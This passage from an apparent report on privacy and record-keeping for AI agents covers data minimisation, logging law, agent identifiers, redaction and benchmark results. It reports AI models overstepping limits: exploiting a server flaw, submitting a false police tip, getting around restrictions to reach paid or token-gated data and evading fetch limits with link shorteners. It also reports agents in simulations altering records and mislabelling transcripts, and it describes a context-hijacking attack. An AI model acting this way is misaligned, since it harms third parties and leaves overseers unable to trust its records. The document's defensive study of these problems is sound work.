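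The theory gives less help where no norms exist yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across many services, so the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance. Whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory is still disputed. Agreement among those who use it is weak evidence that it is right. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a legal critique, reports that scientists who discuss the theory understand it to varying degrees, but none dissent from it.

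*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) summarises Nissenbaum's further test for a new practice that conflicts with an old norm. The test is to consider the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values, and finally the purposes of the context. The new practice can therefore pass the test despite the conflict.

### Advertising and fraud prevention

Many websites are free because advertisers pay for them, and publishers can fairly object that an agent that reads an article and refuses all tracking takes the product without paying. The Movement for an Open Web, on the advertising industry's side, also criticised a draft of W3C's privacy principles for its treatment of consent and of browsers that act on a consumer's behalf (MOW, 2022).

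W3C answers part of the objection by separating a user's goals from what it calls ancillary uses, which mainly benefit somebody else. Billing advertisers, one of its examples, can usually be done with totals over many visitors, so a site can charge for its ads without learning who saw them. Targeting requires some information about the visitor, and targeted ads probably earn a publisher more. A loyal agent doesn't have to make up that difference with the user's data, but it still can't break an agreement. W3C's draft on user agents allows software to help the user make a "credible commitment" to a page in return for the page's services, and to honour it afterwards. A small payment per article could be such a commitment.

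Fraud prevention gives a shop a better claim to data. To catch people using stolen cards, a shop may look at the network address, the fingerprint and the customer's earlier visits, and an agent with an empty profile looks suspicious on all three counts. Under the GDPR's recitals, strictly necessary processing to prevent fraud is a legitimate interest. W3C accepts such collection provided the service takes technical and legal steps to prevent other uses of the data, such as growing the business. It also warns that a service may be tempted to write its rules to justify collecting more data. So a shop could reasonably ask for a fingerprint at checkout, but has little reason to take one from somebody comparing mattresses.

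### Personalisation, repair and abuse detection

Users often want an agent to remember them so that they don't have to repeat, for example, that they always need evening appointments. W3C's version of data minimisation allows this, because it permits data transfers that serve a user's goals or match the user's wishes and interests. Problems arise when an agent uses a remembered fact in a different setting. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a user who shares medical information while seeking health advice, which the system later draws on while writing an email to a colleague. This breaks the norms under which the user disclosed the information, even though the same vendor holds the data throughout. An agent can therefore offer personalisation and still respect those norms, provided that it keeps each memory to the setting it came from.

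Vendors also need traces to repair their products. Error counts, version numbers and durations reveal little about anybody, so the claim that traces disclose more than the task needs is weakest for them. But some faults depend on the content of a page or file, and counts won't explain those. W3C considers a bug report a suitable moment to ask for permission, since the user wants the fault fixed and can decide whether to attach the session. It could not agree on whether users should be able to turn off every kind of measurement. Those who want to leave measurement on argue that turning it off can make a browser easier to fingerprint, and those who want users to have the choice reply that sites collect more when collection becomes easier.

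Detecting abuse is harder to reconcile with minimal traces, because a vendor may have to read prompts to learn that a customer is attacking someone's network. Monitoring everyone also exposes people who have done nothing wrong, and W3C says this extra collection is not always appropriate. Its conditions are that the service explains what data it uses for protection and does not use that data for anything else. The hidden marker in Claude Code recorded only a small fact, but it failed the first condition because Anthropic told nobody about it.

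### Reconstructing harm

An agent can also harm people who have never used it, and someone then has to find out what it did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved.

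According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a police web page about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote in a form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the site gave no description.

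The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the message in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Anthropic knew that its model had written the tip, and the website's records showed what had happened to it. If either had not kept records, nobody could have said with confidence that the tip had done no harm.

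Records alone were not enough, because the false tip went unreported for more than eleven weeks, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The best evidence for keeping records for a long time comes from Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff identified that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. They scanned it and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. A rule to delete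 all records after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence of that incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The first pass needed only a few strings from each run, so a vendor could in principle keep a small index of outside contacts for years and delete the full text much sooner. However, an index can only show that something happened, not explain it. If a model used a link shortener, an index of requested addresses might contain only the shortener's name.

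Keeping traces minimal therefore cannot mean keeping no records, because investigators need some to reconstruct harm. But none of these investigations drew on a tracker, an advertiser or an analytics supplier. They relied on records from the company that ran the agent and the site where it acted. Most of the transcripts that Anthropic lists came from tests and training, and those can be kept for years without exposing any customer.

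### Agent identifiers and activity logs

The police website had a copy of the tip, but evidently nothing in it led the police to Anthropic. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers for such situations, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would accompany selected outputs, such as a request to an outside service, and show which AI agent, if any, was involved. It could also carry an "agent card" with more information about the system.

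*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It considers identifiers most warranted for agents that can have a large effect on the world, such as those that make financial transactions or contact real people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, intermediate outputs and handoffs to other agents, with a separate identifier for every agent so that investigators can tell otherwise identical ones apart. It notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, makes such logging mandatory. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to produce detailed records of their activities automatically.

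*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for a new identifier because the login tokens that agents use today cannot link one agent's activity across several services, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. A privacy advocate would object that third-party cookies also work by linking people's activity across services. The paper acknowledges that a leaked log of identifiers could help attackers pick out valuable targets.

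A vendor can avoid most of this by giving each website a different identifier. It could, for example, compute

ID = HMAC(k, session + website)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key, here k, which only the vendor holds. In the physiotherapist task, the clinic and the map service would receive unrelated strings and could not use them to match their records. If the clinic complained about a false booking, the vendor could compute the string for each session that ran that day and find the session that matches. The vendor can link visits across sites, but it already holds the session traces. Sites could still try to match visitors by fingerprint or network address.

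An identifier reveals that the visitor is an agent, which may lead a site to block it. It therefore makes sense to leave the identifier out when the agent only reads a public page, and to require one when the agent pays, books, files a report or writes to a person.

### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, in particular events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. High-risk systems, most of which the Act lists by use in Annex III, include an agent that ranks job applicants but normally not one that books its user's physiotherapy. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

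These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, states that the delay does not cover the transparency duty on providers of AI systems that interact directly with people. A vendor whose agent chats with a clinic's receptionist therefore cannot rely on the delay to avoid disclosing that the agent is an AI.

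Article 30 of the GDPR requires most companies to keep a register of their data processing. The register lists purposes, recipients and planned deletion dates, not individuals' actions. German law requires those who treat patients to keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends.

A duty to log and a duty to minimise can apply to the same record without conflict. The AI Act describes which events to log and sets a minimum period for keeping the log, while the GDPR limits what the log contains and how long it can be kept. For the agent that ranks applicants, the log might hold the time, the program's version, each application's reference number and rank, and the name of the person who reviewed the ranking. The applicants' CVs would stay in the recruitment files. The employer would delete the log after six months unless a rejected applicant had brought a claim.

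### Disclosing less and hiding conduct

Refusing cookies, leaving optional fields empty and switching off usage reports reduce what outsiders learn. If an agent deleted a transcript after a mistake, denied submitting a form or told a website it was a person, it would be hiding what it did. The difference is whether someone entitled to an account of the agent's conduct can still get one.

The user is always entitled to a trace of what the agent did. W3C's draft on user agents requires software that acts automatically for a user to communicate its actions and their consequences clearly. A model's own summary is not enough, since more than a third of the sessions that leaked information in *AgentTell* ended with a false reassurance. In simulations that Anthropic published in July 2026, agents also altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The program around the model should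 therefore write the log and store it where the model cannot change it.

Legitimate overseers include the vendor when it checks the safety of its own model, an employer that has told its staff what it monitors, and a court or regulator with legal powers. They are entitled to see what the agent did, and only as much about the user as they need to judge the agent's conduct. An investigator may need to know that the agent submitted a clinic's form at 21:16 against its instructions, but often doesn't need to see the complaint the patient typed into it.

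### Refusing cookies on a free news site

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise five articles from a free news site, and the site shows a banner for accepting tracking. Nissenbaum's test for new practices is useful here because, by an old norm, readers get free news and put up with advertising.

The publisher's interest counts, but accepting tracking would serve it badly. No person sees the ads whether the agent accepts or refuses, so the advertiser gets nothing for its money, and accepting fills the user's profile with articles the user never opened. The political values at stake include the freedom to read without giving advertisers a list of what one reads. News exists to inform people, and somebody has to fund it. On balance, the agent should refuse tracking and leave the ads alone, and the industry needs another way for agents to pay.

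Some sites will require users to accept tracking or buy a subscription. W3C says that companies must not retaliate against people who refuse non-essential processing, but that ending a service is not retaliation when someone withholds data essential to it. Publishers and privacy advocates disagree about whether advertising data is essential to a free newspaper, and W3C's wording does not resolve that. Either way, the agent should stop and let the user choose. Bypassing the barrier would resemble the conduct that Anthropic reported, in which Claude reached data behind a fee.

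### Making a medical booking

A clinic needs a patient's name, phone number and complaint to book an appointment. W3C wants software to support people who give sites invented details, such as a separate email address for each site. That works for a newsletter, but a false name or complaint in a clinic's files could lead to the wrong treatment, so an agent that minimizes traces must still give the clinic accurate information.

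The danger is where else the facts go. *PrivacyFlow* describes three ways agents commonly disclose too much, and all three could happen here. The agent could send more detail than the task requires, by telling the clinic about the lost job. It could reach too wide an audience, by writing "physiotherapist, back pain" in a calendar that colleagues share. Or it could omit the sensitive fact but still reveal it, by entering only the clinic's street address, which a colleague may recognise.

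*Capable but Careless* includes a prompt that tells the agent to work out who will read each output before writing it. A calendar entry, for instance, reaches every invitee. An agent following this prompt for the booking would put the full complaint on the clinic's form but only "appointment, 18:30" in the shared calendar.

### An employer that asks for full prompts

An employer pays for the agent and is responsible for what the agent does on the company's systems, so the employer can claim to be the agent's principal as much as the employee can. That gives the employer a good case for knowing what the agent did, but a weaker one for reading everything the employee typed.

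W3C says that software should report a user's behaviour to an administrator only when necessary to enforce reasonable constraints, and that the user must know about it. It expects developers to refuse unreasonable requests even if they lose sales. The GDPR has much the same effect, because employers do not need the text of prompts for their usual purposes.

An employer might want to keep the full text of prompts because it cannot know in advance which one will matter after a leak of customer data. The text could stay on the employee's machine or in a store that managers cannot open. After an incident, a named investigator would open the sessions from the relevant hours and log the access. This takes more work than searching an archive of everyone's prompts, and an employee who caused the leak might delete the evidence from their laptop. An employer with a serious insider threat could justify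 central storage for a few weeks, but not for years.

### A user who wants the agent's errors erased

Some of an agent's errors affect only its user. If the agent searched for a psychotherapist instead of a physiotherapist, the user has good reason to want the record deleted, and nobody else has an interest in keeping it. W3C counts erasure among people's rights over their data, and Article 17 of the GDPR makes that right enforceable.

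The gym case is different because the agent removed another person from the waitlist, and that person may have a legal claim. Article 17 allows a company to keep data that it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim. The gym could also need the record to find and fix the flaw. The vendor should therefore keep the requests to the booking system, with their times, but could still erase the rest of the conversation if the user wants that.

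Users may delete transcripts from their own computers, much as they may throw away letters. Once a dispute has begun, though, deletion can amount to destroying evidence. An agent should carry out an ordinary request to clear its history, but it should not delete records of its own mistakes on its own initiative.

### Deciding by recipient

The table applies these judgements to each recipient. The AI Act's six-month retention period is a legal minimum only for high-risk systems, and the other periods are suggested starting points.

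| Recipient | Purpose | Least data that serves it | Holder | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Checking what the agent did | The complete session trace | The user's machine or account | As long as the user wants, and until any dispute ends |
| Vendor, for model traffic | Answering the request; detecting abuse | The prompt and the parts of pages and files that the task needs | The vendor, or nobody outside if the model runs locally | Until the run ends; up to 30 days for abuse checks |
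| Vendor, for repair | Finding faults | Version, type of error, duration; a trace only if the user sends it | The vendor | Until the vendor has fixed the fault |
| Vendor, for accountability | Reconstructing harm | Actions that changed something outside, with time, site and session identifier | The vendor, out of the agent's reach | Six months, longer if there is a claim |
| Advertisers | Paying for ads and counting sales | Totals for each campaign | The company that sells the ads | Until both sides have settled the bill |
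| Websites | Showing a page; completing a transaction; preventing fraud | The page request; required fields; an identifier when the agent pays, books or writes to somebody | The website | One visit for reading; the legal period for transactions |
| Third-party trackers | None that the task needs | Nothing, unless the user has chosen otherwise | Nobody | None |
| Tool servers | Answering a call | That call's arguments, without a lasting user identifier | The tool provider | A few days, for repairing faults |
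| Network operators | Carrying traffic | Destination and volume | The operator | While the connection lasts, unless the law requires more |
| Employers | Costs, support and security | Team totals; pseudonymous security events; content only from sessions under investigation | The employer, with content closed to managers | A year for totals, weeks for events and content |
| People the agent has harmed | Learning what happened and seeking redress | The action that affected them, its time, and who is responsible | The vendor or the user, who passes on the relevant part | Until the claim ends |

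## Reducing what an agent discloses and checking the result

A user who knows how little data each recipient needs must still get the agent to send no more than that. The measures below are listed in the order the data moves, from what the agent can read to what the vendor stores. Most affect only one or two recipients, so the choice depends on who the user wants to keep the data from.

### Why an instruction is not enough

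The easiest measure is to add a line to the prompt asking the agent to protect the user's privacy. Li and Xu (2026) tested this in *ToolMinimize* with 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Three models wrote the tool calls, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with instructions and examples about minimising personal data.

| Model | Calls with unneeded personal details, ordinary prompt | The same, with privacy instructions |
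|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models disclosed the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs" to the manager. The instructions failed completely on five requests, which concerned addiction, child custody, a sexual health clinic, directions to a rehabilitation centre, and bankruptcy.

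These models date from 2024, and newer ones respond better. *Capable but Careless* tested several defences on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, including a prompt telling the model to read only the fields the task requires and ignore neighbouring rows. Each defence cut leakage for each model by roughly 30 to 51 percentage points, depending on the defence and the kind of leak, and also made the results more useful.

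Instructions alone are not enough, though, because they reach only the model. An instruction had no effect on the part of Grok Build that uploaded repositories. The model may also fail to treat an action as a disclosure. In *AgentTell*, agents under a privacy instruction still gave the secret away in 61% of sessions by choosing the option that matched it. Asking the user to approve each message helps only partly, since people often accept drafts that disclose more than they would have written themselves.

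### Giving the agent less to begin with

An agent cannot disclose information it never had, so withholding information limits disclosure to every recipient. Users can leave irrelevant details out of the prompt, which raised task success by as much as 17.9 points in Roh and colleagues' shopping tests. They can also disconnect accounts the task doesn't need, or give a coding agent a copy of the project without its Git history. This takes some effort, and the agent occasionally has to ask for a missing fact.

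Agents also fetch unneeded data on their own. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,182 cases. In one, the agent needs two laboratory values from a patient's record. It can request only those two fields, or it can request `*`, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address. In other cases, the unneeded data is an unrelated file, an older record, or a document marked as confidential.

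The ten agents fetched more data than the task required in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest rate but completed only 54% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest and completed 86%. More capable agents tended to overfetch more, but GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and overfetched in only 20.6% of cases, so a high completion rate doesn't require frequent overfetching. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the records are invented.

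With a remote model, everything the agent fetches goes to the vendor, even if the agent never mentions it again. A privacy instruction reduced overfetching in all five agents that received one, but more than half of it remained in each. Confidentiality labels did not reliably help. When questioned afterwards, five of the ten agents disclosed more in the cases with labels than in the others, but the two groups contained different cases, so the labels may not be the cause.

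The researchers recommend limits that the agent cannot override, such as tools that return only certain fields. For the physiotherapist task, a calendar tool could answer "free" or "busy" for each evening without returning the entries. Tool developers are well placed to make this change, since *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the excess data passed between tools to the tools' broad design.

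Users may tire of granting every permission by hand, so *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, describes a program trained to predict people's decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time, which means about one decision in seven was wrong. Such a program could reasonably decide whether an agent may see a shopping list, but users should decide about access to medical records themselves.

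### Filtering what the agent passes on

Some tasks need an agent with broad access to talk to an outsider, who may try to extract more of the user's data than the task requires. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) calls one such attempt context hijacking. In its example, a restaurant's booking service claims that aliens are invading and that the agent must reveal its user's data to save Earth.

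Their defence uses two models. In the physiotherapist task it would work like this:

1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. One model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's full profile. It releases the name, phone number, complaint and free evenings, and withholds the job loss.
3. Another model talks to the clinic and has only the released facts.
4. If the clinic asks for something else, such as a date of birth, the agent has to go back to the user.

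The minimiser never sees the clinic's messages, so no story in them can change its decision. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the private data from plain questions but only 45% from a single hijacking question. The two-model design protected 97% but was slightly less useful. The tests used invented profiles, and the outsider could ask only one question.

The design protects users from the clinic but not from the vendor, which receives the whole profile if the minimiser runs on its servers. Keeping data from the vendor requires a filter on the user's own machine. *Minim* (2026) describes one that scores how necessary and how sensitive each element of a web page is, then passes the element on, hides its value while keeping its place on the page, or removes it. In 662 tests, it blocked about 90% of the content that the task did not need, and the agent's model received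 around 12% of the pages' content. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that do simple work locally and send hard subtasks to the cloud. Its filter targets irrelevant context, leftovers from earlier tasks, and details that are more specific than the subtask requires.

Filters can be so strict that agents can't finish their tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents PrivacyChecker, which lists each flow of information the agent is about to cause and judges whether it is appropriate. It can run inside the system prompt, inside a tool, or as a separate gate. Li and Xu tested their own version, which blocked every call that carried highly sensitive data to an outside company, and only 3% of their scenarios could be completed. Nearly all the scenarios contained such data, so the result shows the effect of blanket blocking and is not a fair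 measure of a checker that judges each flow.

### Redacting secrets

Secret redaction replaces passwords and access keys with placeholders such as `SECRET_1` before a file's text leaves the machine. The software looks for known formats, such as the fixed opening letters of Amazon's access keys, and for strings that look random. A local program can restore the real value when the agent runs a command that needs it. Redaction protects the user from the vendor and from anyone who later reads the vendor's or the employer's logs.

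Redaction is weakest at recognizing what to remove. A filter that looks for known formats or random-looking strings can miss a password like "sunflower" and remove a Git commit identifier, which looks random but isn't secret. Pattern matching also misses personal data. Li and Xu's patterns found only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Using a small language-analysis program as well raised this to 73.9% and added 26 milliseconds per call.

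Redaction by file name is weaker still. ZCode's filter, for example, excluded key files but let the Git history through. It is safer to keep secrets out of the project folder and to give the agent its own short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, so that a leaked key is of little use even if the scanner missed it.

### Sending tools less precise information

Duan and colleagues found that most of what a tool provider can infer comes from the arguments of the calls. Business tools receive many needless arguments, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured in *ToolPrivacyBench* using 2,150 cases. They invented 1,150 of the cases and adapted the rest from existing tests of tool use. Each invented case is a procedure with several tools, such as a clinic visit that runs through registration, payment, prescription, a message to the patient, and a handoff to another team.

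For every private fact and every tool, the researchers decided whether the tool needed the fact. The symptom belongs in the registration and the prescription, and the last digits of the payment card belong only in the payment. Nine agents then did the work against simulated business systems, which logged what they received. The over-disclosure rate is

forbidden disclosures that occurred / forbidden disclosures that were possible

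If each of five tools had no need for four of the facts, 20 forbidden disclosures would be possible, and an agent that made four of them would score 20%.

| Agent, invented cases | Task success | Over-disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.8 | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.9 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5 | 16.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 27.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 92.3 | 28.6% |

All nine agents completed most of the work, but none came close to zero over-disclosure. Over-disclosure was highest in support tickets, at 51.4%, followed by handoffs at 34.8%. It usually occurred in free text, and more than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes that agents wrote contained at least one fact the recipient did not need. In one run, GPT-5.5 kept to the limits while registering a patient, then put the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance and card digits into the handoff summary.

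The standard is strict enough to forbid including the patient's name in a handoff, a practice many clinics would consider normal. Including card digits is harder to defend. Two people who relabelled a sample agreed closely, which shows that the rules were clear but doesn't establish whether real workplaces follow them.

A tool's schema, the list of fields and descriptions that the model reads before it writes a call, can encourage an agent to overshare. Shahriar Shayesteh and Shomir Wilson presented a paper at the *Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (PrivateNLP, 2026) on how schemas may invite this. A field named "notes" prompts an agent to fill it, much as an empty box on a paper form prompts a person. A developer can remove the field or describe it as "status only, no personal details", and can test the change by running the same task with the old and new schemas.

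Other software can correct the arguments after the agent has written them. The program by Li and Xu sits between the agent and the tool and makes four kinds of change:

- It deletes an optional field, such as a note about the user's job.
- It makes a value more general, turning a hospital's street address into "New York, NY" for a weather service.
- It replaces a value with a harmless one, such as `user@example.com`.
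- It shortens a value, for example by rounding coordinates.

They score each call before and after the change with a privacy cost:

PC = Σ S × E × N

The sum covers the personal details in the call. S is the sensitivity of the detail, from 1 to 4. E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1.0 for an outside company without a data contract. N is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if not. In the weather call, the hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and ZIP code score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the change, the score is 0.

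In 307 calls written by three live models, the program cut measured disclosure by 81 to 92% and typically took under two milliseconds per call. These figures overstate the protection because the measure counts only details that the program detects, and the program misses many direct identifiers. In 20 trials against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map tasks in which the program had removed an address that the map needed.

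In the physiotherapist task, the agent could ask the map server for clinics in the whole postcode district and let a program on the laptop sort them by distance. The server would then receive the district but not the street.

Some agents guess which tool they will need next and call it early to save time. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tool's provider keeps what such a call disclosed even if the agent ends up not needing it. Administrators should switch off early calls to outside servers wherever the agent allows it.

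### A fresh profile and a fresh context for each site

A fresh browser profile removes the cookies and logins that connect a visit to the user's history, but it does not remove the network address or the fingerprint of the user's computer.

The profile covers only the browser's memory, not the model's. In *AgentTell*, agents' choices on one site leaked facts they had read on the previous one, but agents that had never seen those facts mostly chose the neutral option. The remedy is to start a new conversation for each site and include only the facts that site needs.

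The task still has to be divided, which a main agent could do by reading the calendar, then starting a separate agent for each clinic with the instruction "find a free slot on Tuesday or Thursday evening". This adds model calls, and the vendor still sees all the conversations.

### Blocking trackers and sending opt-out signals

A tracker blocker checks each request against a list of known advertising and analytics servers and stops any that match. It works regardless of what the agent clicks, so it also protects users whose agents accept cookies against instructions. A blocker installed as a browser extension protects only that browser, so it has to be in the one the agent uses. A blocker for a whole home or office network covers every browser there, but not one running in the vendor's cloud.

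Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents, and only Comet had a built-in blocker. Blocking breaks some pages, some publishers refuse visitors who block ads, and the rest earn less. A blocker also cannot stop a site from passing on data from its own server, which is one way shops can report purchases to OpenAI.

Global Privacy Control is free and breaks few pages, but it is only a request, and its legal force depends on where the user lives. It is worth using alongside a blocker because it also applies to data the site itself collects and might sell.

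### Running the model locally

If the model runs on the user's computer, model traffic never leaves it. This limits what the vendor receives more than any other measure does, but it doesn't limit what the agent sends to anyone else. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of a local agent that checks the weather at the user's doctor's office and sends the exact coordinates to an outside service. In the paper's early tests of a smart-home agent, most tool calls contained personal or sensitive details.

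Running a model on the user's own computer requires a capable machine and usually means using a weaker model. In *PrivacyPeek*, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which a well-equipped laptop can run, completed 80% of the tasks, compared with 86% for GPT-5.1. That gap is probably wider on long or difficult tasks than on these short ones. The two models fetched too much information about equally often. A weaker model may also disclose more to tools. In the invented cases of *ToolPrivacyBench*, Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, over-disclosed about one and a half times as often as GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 is too large for a laptop, but the result suggests that a model under the user's control won't necessarily disclose less.

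### Remote models in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in memory that the machine's own operator cannot read. A vendor can use them to offer a large model without seeing the prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the company announced in 2024, follows this pattern. In outline:

1. The processor encrypts the memory in which the model runs.
2. It computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
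3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved software.
4. Only if both match does the device encrypt the prompt. It uses a public key, and the private key that unlocks the prompt exists only inside the sealed memory.

The user then relies on the chip's maker, on whoever inspects the approved software, and on the absence of flaws, rather than on the vendor's promise. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken this kind of protection on several processors, and a vendor has that access. The method also makes it harder for the vendor to detect abuse.

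Through an intercepting proxy, sealed processing looks much like ZCode's snapshots, because both appear as an encrypted block that stays unreadable after the proxy removes TLS. The two differ in who holds the key. A tester can check part of this by altering the signed hash on its way to the device. A properly built program will then refuse to send the prompt.

### Contracts for zero retention

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor still receives the data but stores none of a request's content after processing it, so there is no stored content for a later breach, court order or change of policy to expose. Vendors mostly offer these terms to organisations, and the customer loses features that depend on storage. Exceptions are common, such as the one in Z.ai's terms for legal duties and suspected abuse. The contract also doesn't cover the tool servers the agent calls or the observability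 service that receives the employer's logs, so those logs still need the filter described earlier.

Outside testing cannot confirm that a vendor has deleted data, but it can sometimes show that the vendor hasn't. If a service lets customers continue an earlier conversation by sending only its identifier, a tester can try this after the contract takes effect. If the model's reply includes details from the earlier turns, the service has stored them. A failed attempt proves little, because the vendor may keep a copy that customers cannot reach.

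### Where the measures conflict

A fresh browser profile lacks the user's logins, so the agent cannot reorder from a shop account or open a patient portal. It can also trigger a shop's fraud checks. A separate permanent profile for each site is a good compromise, since it preserves the login and still prevents cookies from linking the sites.

A filter has to process all the data to determine what to remove. Li and Xu include an optional step that uses GPT-4o to judge whether each flagged detail is essential. It caught needless details in emails that the basic program had missed, but it took about 0.8 seconds per call, and it sends the sensitive details to OpenAI. A local model avoids that disclosure but makes more mistakes.

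Decoy queries make a network operator's inferences less accurate, but each decoy is another full agent run that the user pays for and websites have to serve. A VPN hides more for less money, but the user has to trust the VPN company.

Measures that keep data from the vendor, such as running the model in sealed hardware or under zero retention, also prevent the vendor from reconstructing what the agent did to a third party. The program around the model should therefore write the log on the user's machine, so the user can produce it if somebody complains.

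### The physiotherapist booking, before and after

In the "before" column, the user pastes the message to a friend that mentions the job loss, and the agent works in the user's everyday browser. In the "after" column, the user has made these changes:

- The prompt contains only the complaint, the area and the request for an evening appointment.
- The calendar is a local file, and its tool returns only the free evenings.
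- A local program filters the pages, and gives the model placeholders for the name and phone number, which it replaces when the agent fills in the form.
- Each clinic gets a new browser profile and a new conversation, with a tracker blocker and Global Privacy Control switched on.
- Usage reporting is off, and the account is a private one.

| Recipient | Before | After | What has to stay because the booking needs it |
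|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The whole message with the job loss, the calendar entries, the full pages, the name, phone number and complaint | The complaint, the area, the free evenings, the relevant parts of the pages, the account | All of the "after" entry with a remote model; nothing with a local one |
| Vendor's analytics suppliers | Session events and errors | Nothing | Nothing |
| Clinic with the free slot | Name, phone number, complaint, existing cookies, perhaps the job loss | Name, phone number, complaint, time of the appointment, network address | **All of the "after" entry** |
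| Clinic without a slot | Page requests with existing cookies | Page requests from an unfamiliar browser | A page request from some network address |
| Third-party trackers | Both clinics' pages, joined to the user's advertising profile | Nothing, if the blocker lists them | Nothing |
| Map server | "Physiotherapist", the full postcode, a lasting identifier | "Physiotherapist", the postcode district | The search term and a rough area |
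| Calendar server | The week's entries | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network operator | The clinics' domains | The same, or only a VPN's address | That a connection exists |
| Employer, on a work account | Whatever it logs | Nothing, on a private device and network | Nothing |

With a remote model, two recipients are still told explicitly about the back pain, including the clinic, which has to know. The map server's operator could also infer it. The changes reduce the trackers' data the most, and blocking trackers takes only a few minutes to set up. Some of the changes could make the booking fail. The tracker blocker may break a clinic's page, the page filter may remove something the agent needs, and a local model may do the task worse.

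The "after" column shows the planned result, which is unconfirmed until somebody captures the traffic. The clinic may also report the booking to an advertising company from its own server, and nothing on the user's side can prevent or detect that.

### A check to repeat after every update

A measure that works in one version of an agent may fail in the next. The tester should save the whole set-up, including test files, prompts, pages and proxy settings, and rerun the test after every update and every change of settings or account. A monthly run is sensible even without an update, because vendors can change an agent's behaviour from the server, as xAI did.

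Each test needs a control, meaning something that must appear in the record if the test worked.

| Test | Control | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the "do not read any files" prompt, in a repository with 200 files of 100 KB of random data | The model request appears | No canary, and less than 5 MB accepted by all hosts together |
| Coding agent told to edit one file | That file's canary appears | No canary from unread, deleted or ignored files |
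| Redaction, with one invented key in a known format and one plain password in the file | The file's ordinary canary appears | Neither secret appears |
| Browser agent on a booking form with optional fields, ten runs | The required fields arrive | No personal data in any optional field |
| Browser agent on a page with test trackers | The page itself loads | No request to the trackers, and `Sec-GPC: 1` on the requests that remain |
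| Invented staff page followed by the clinic page, 30 sessions | The agent reaches the clinic page | The link that matches the user's job in at most three sessions |

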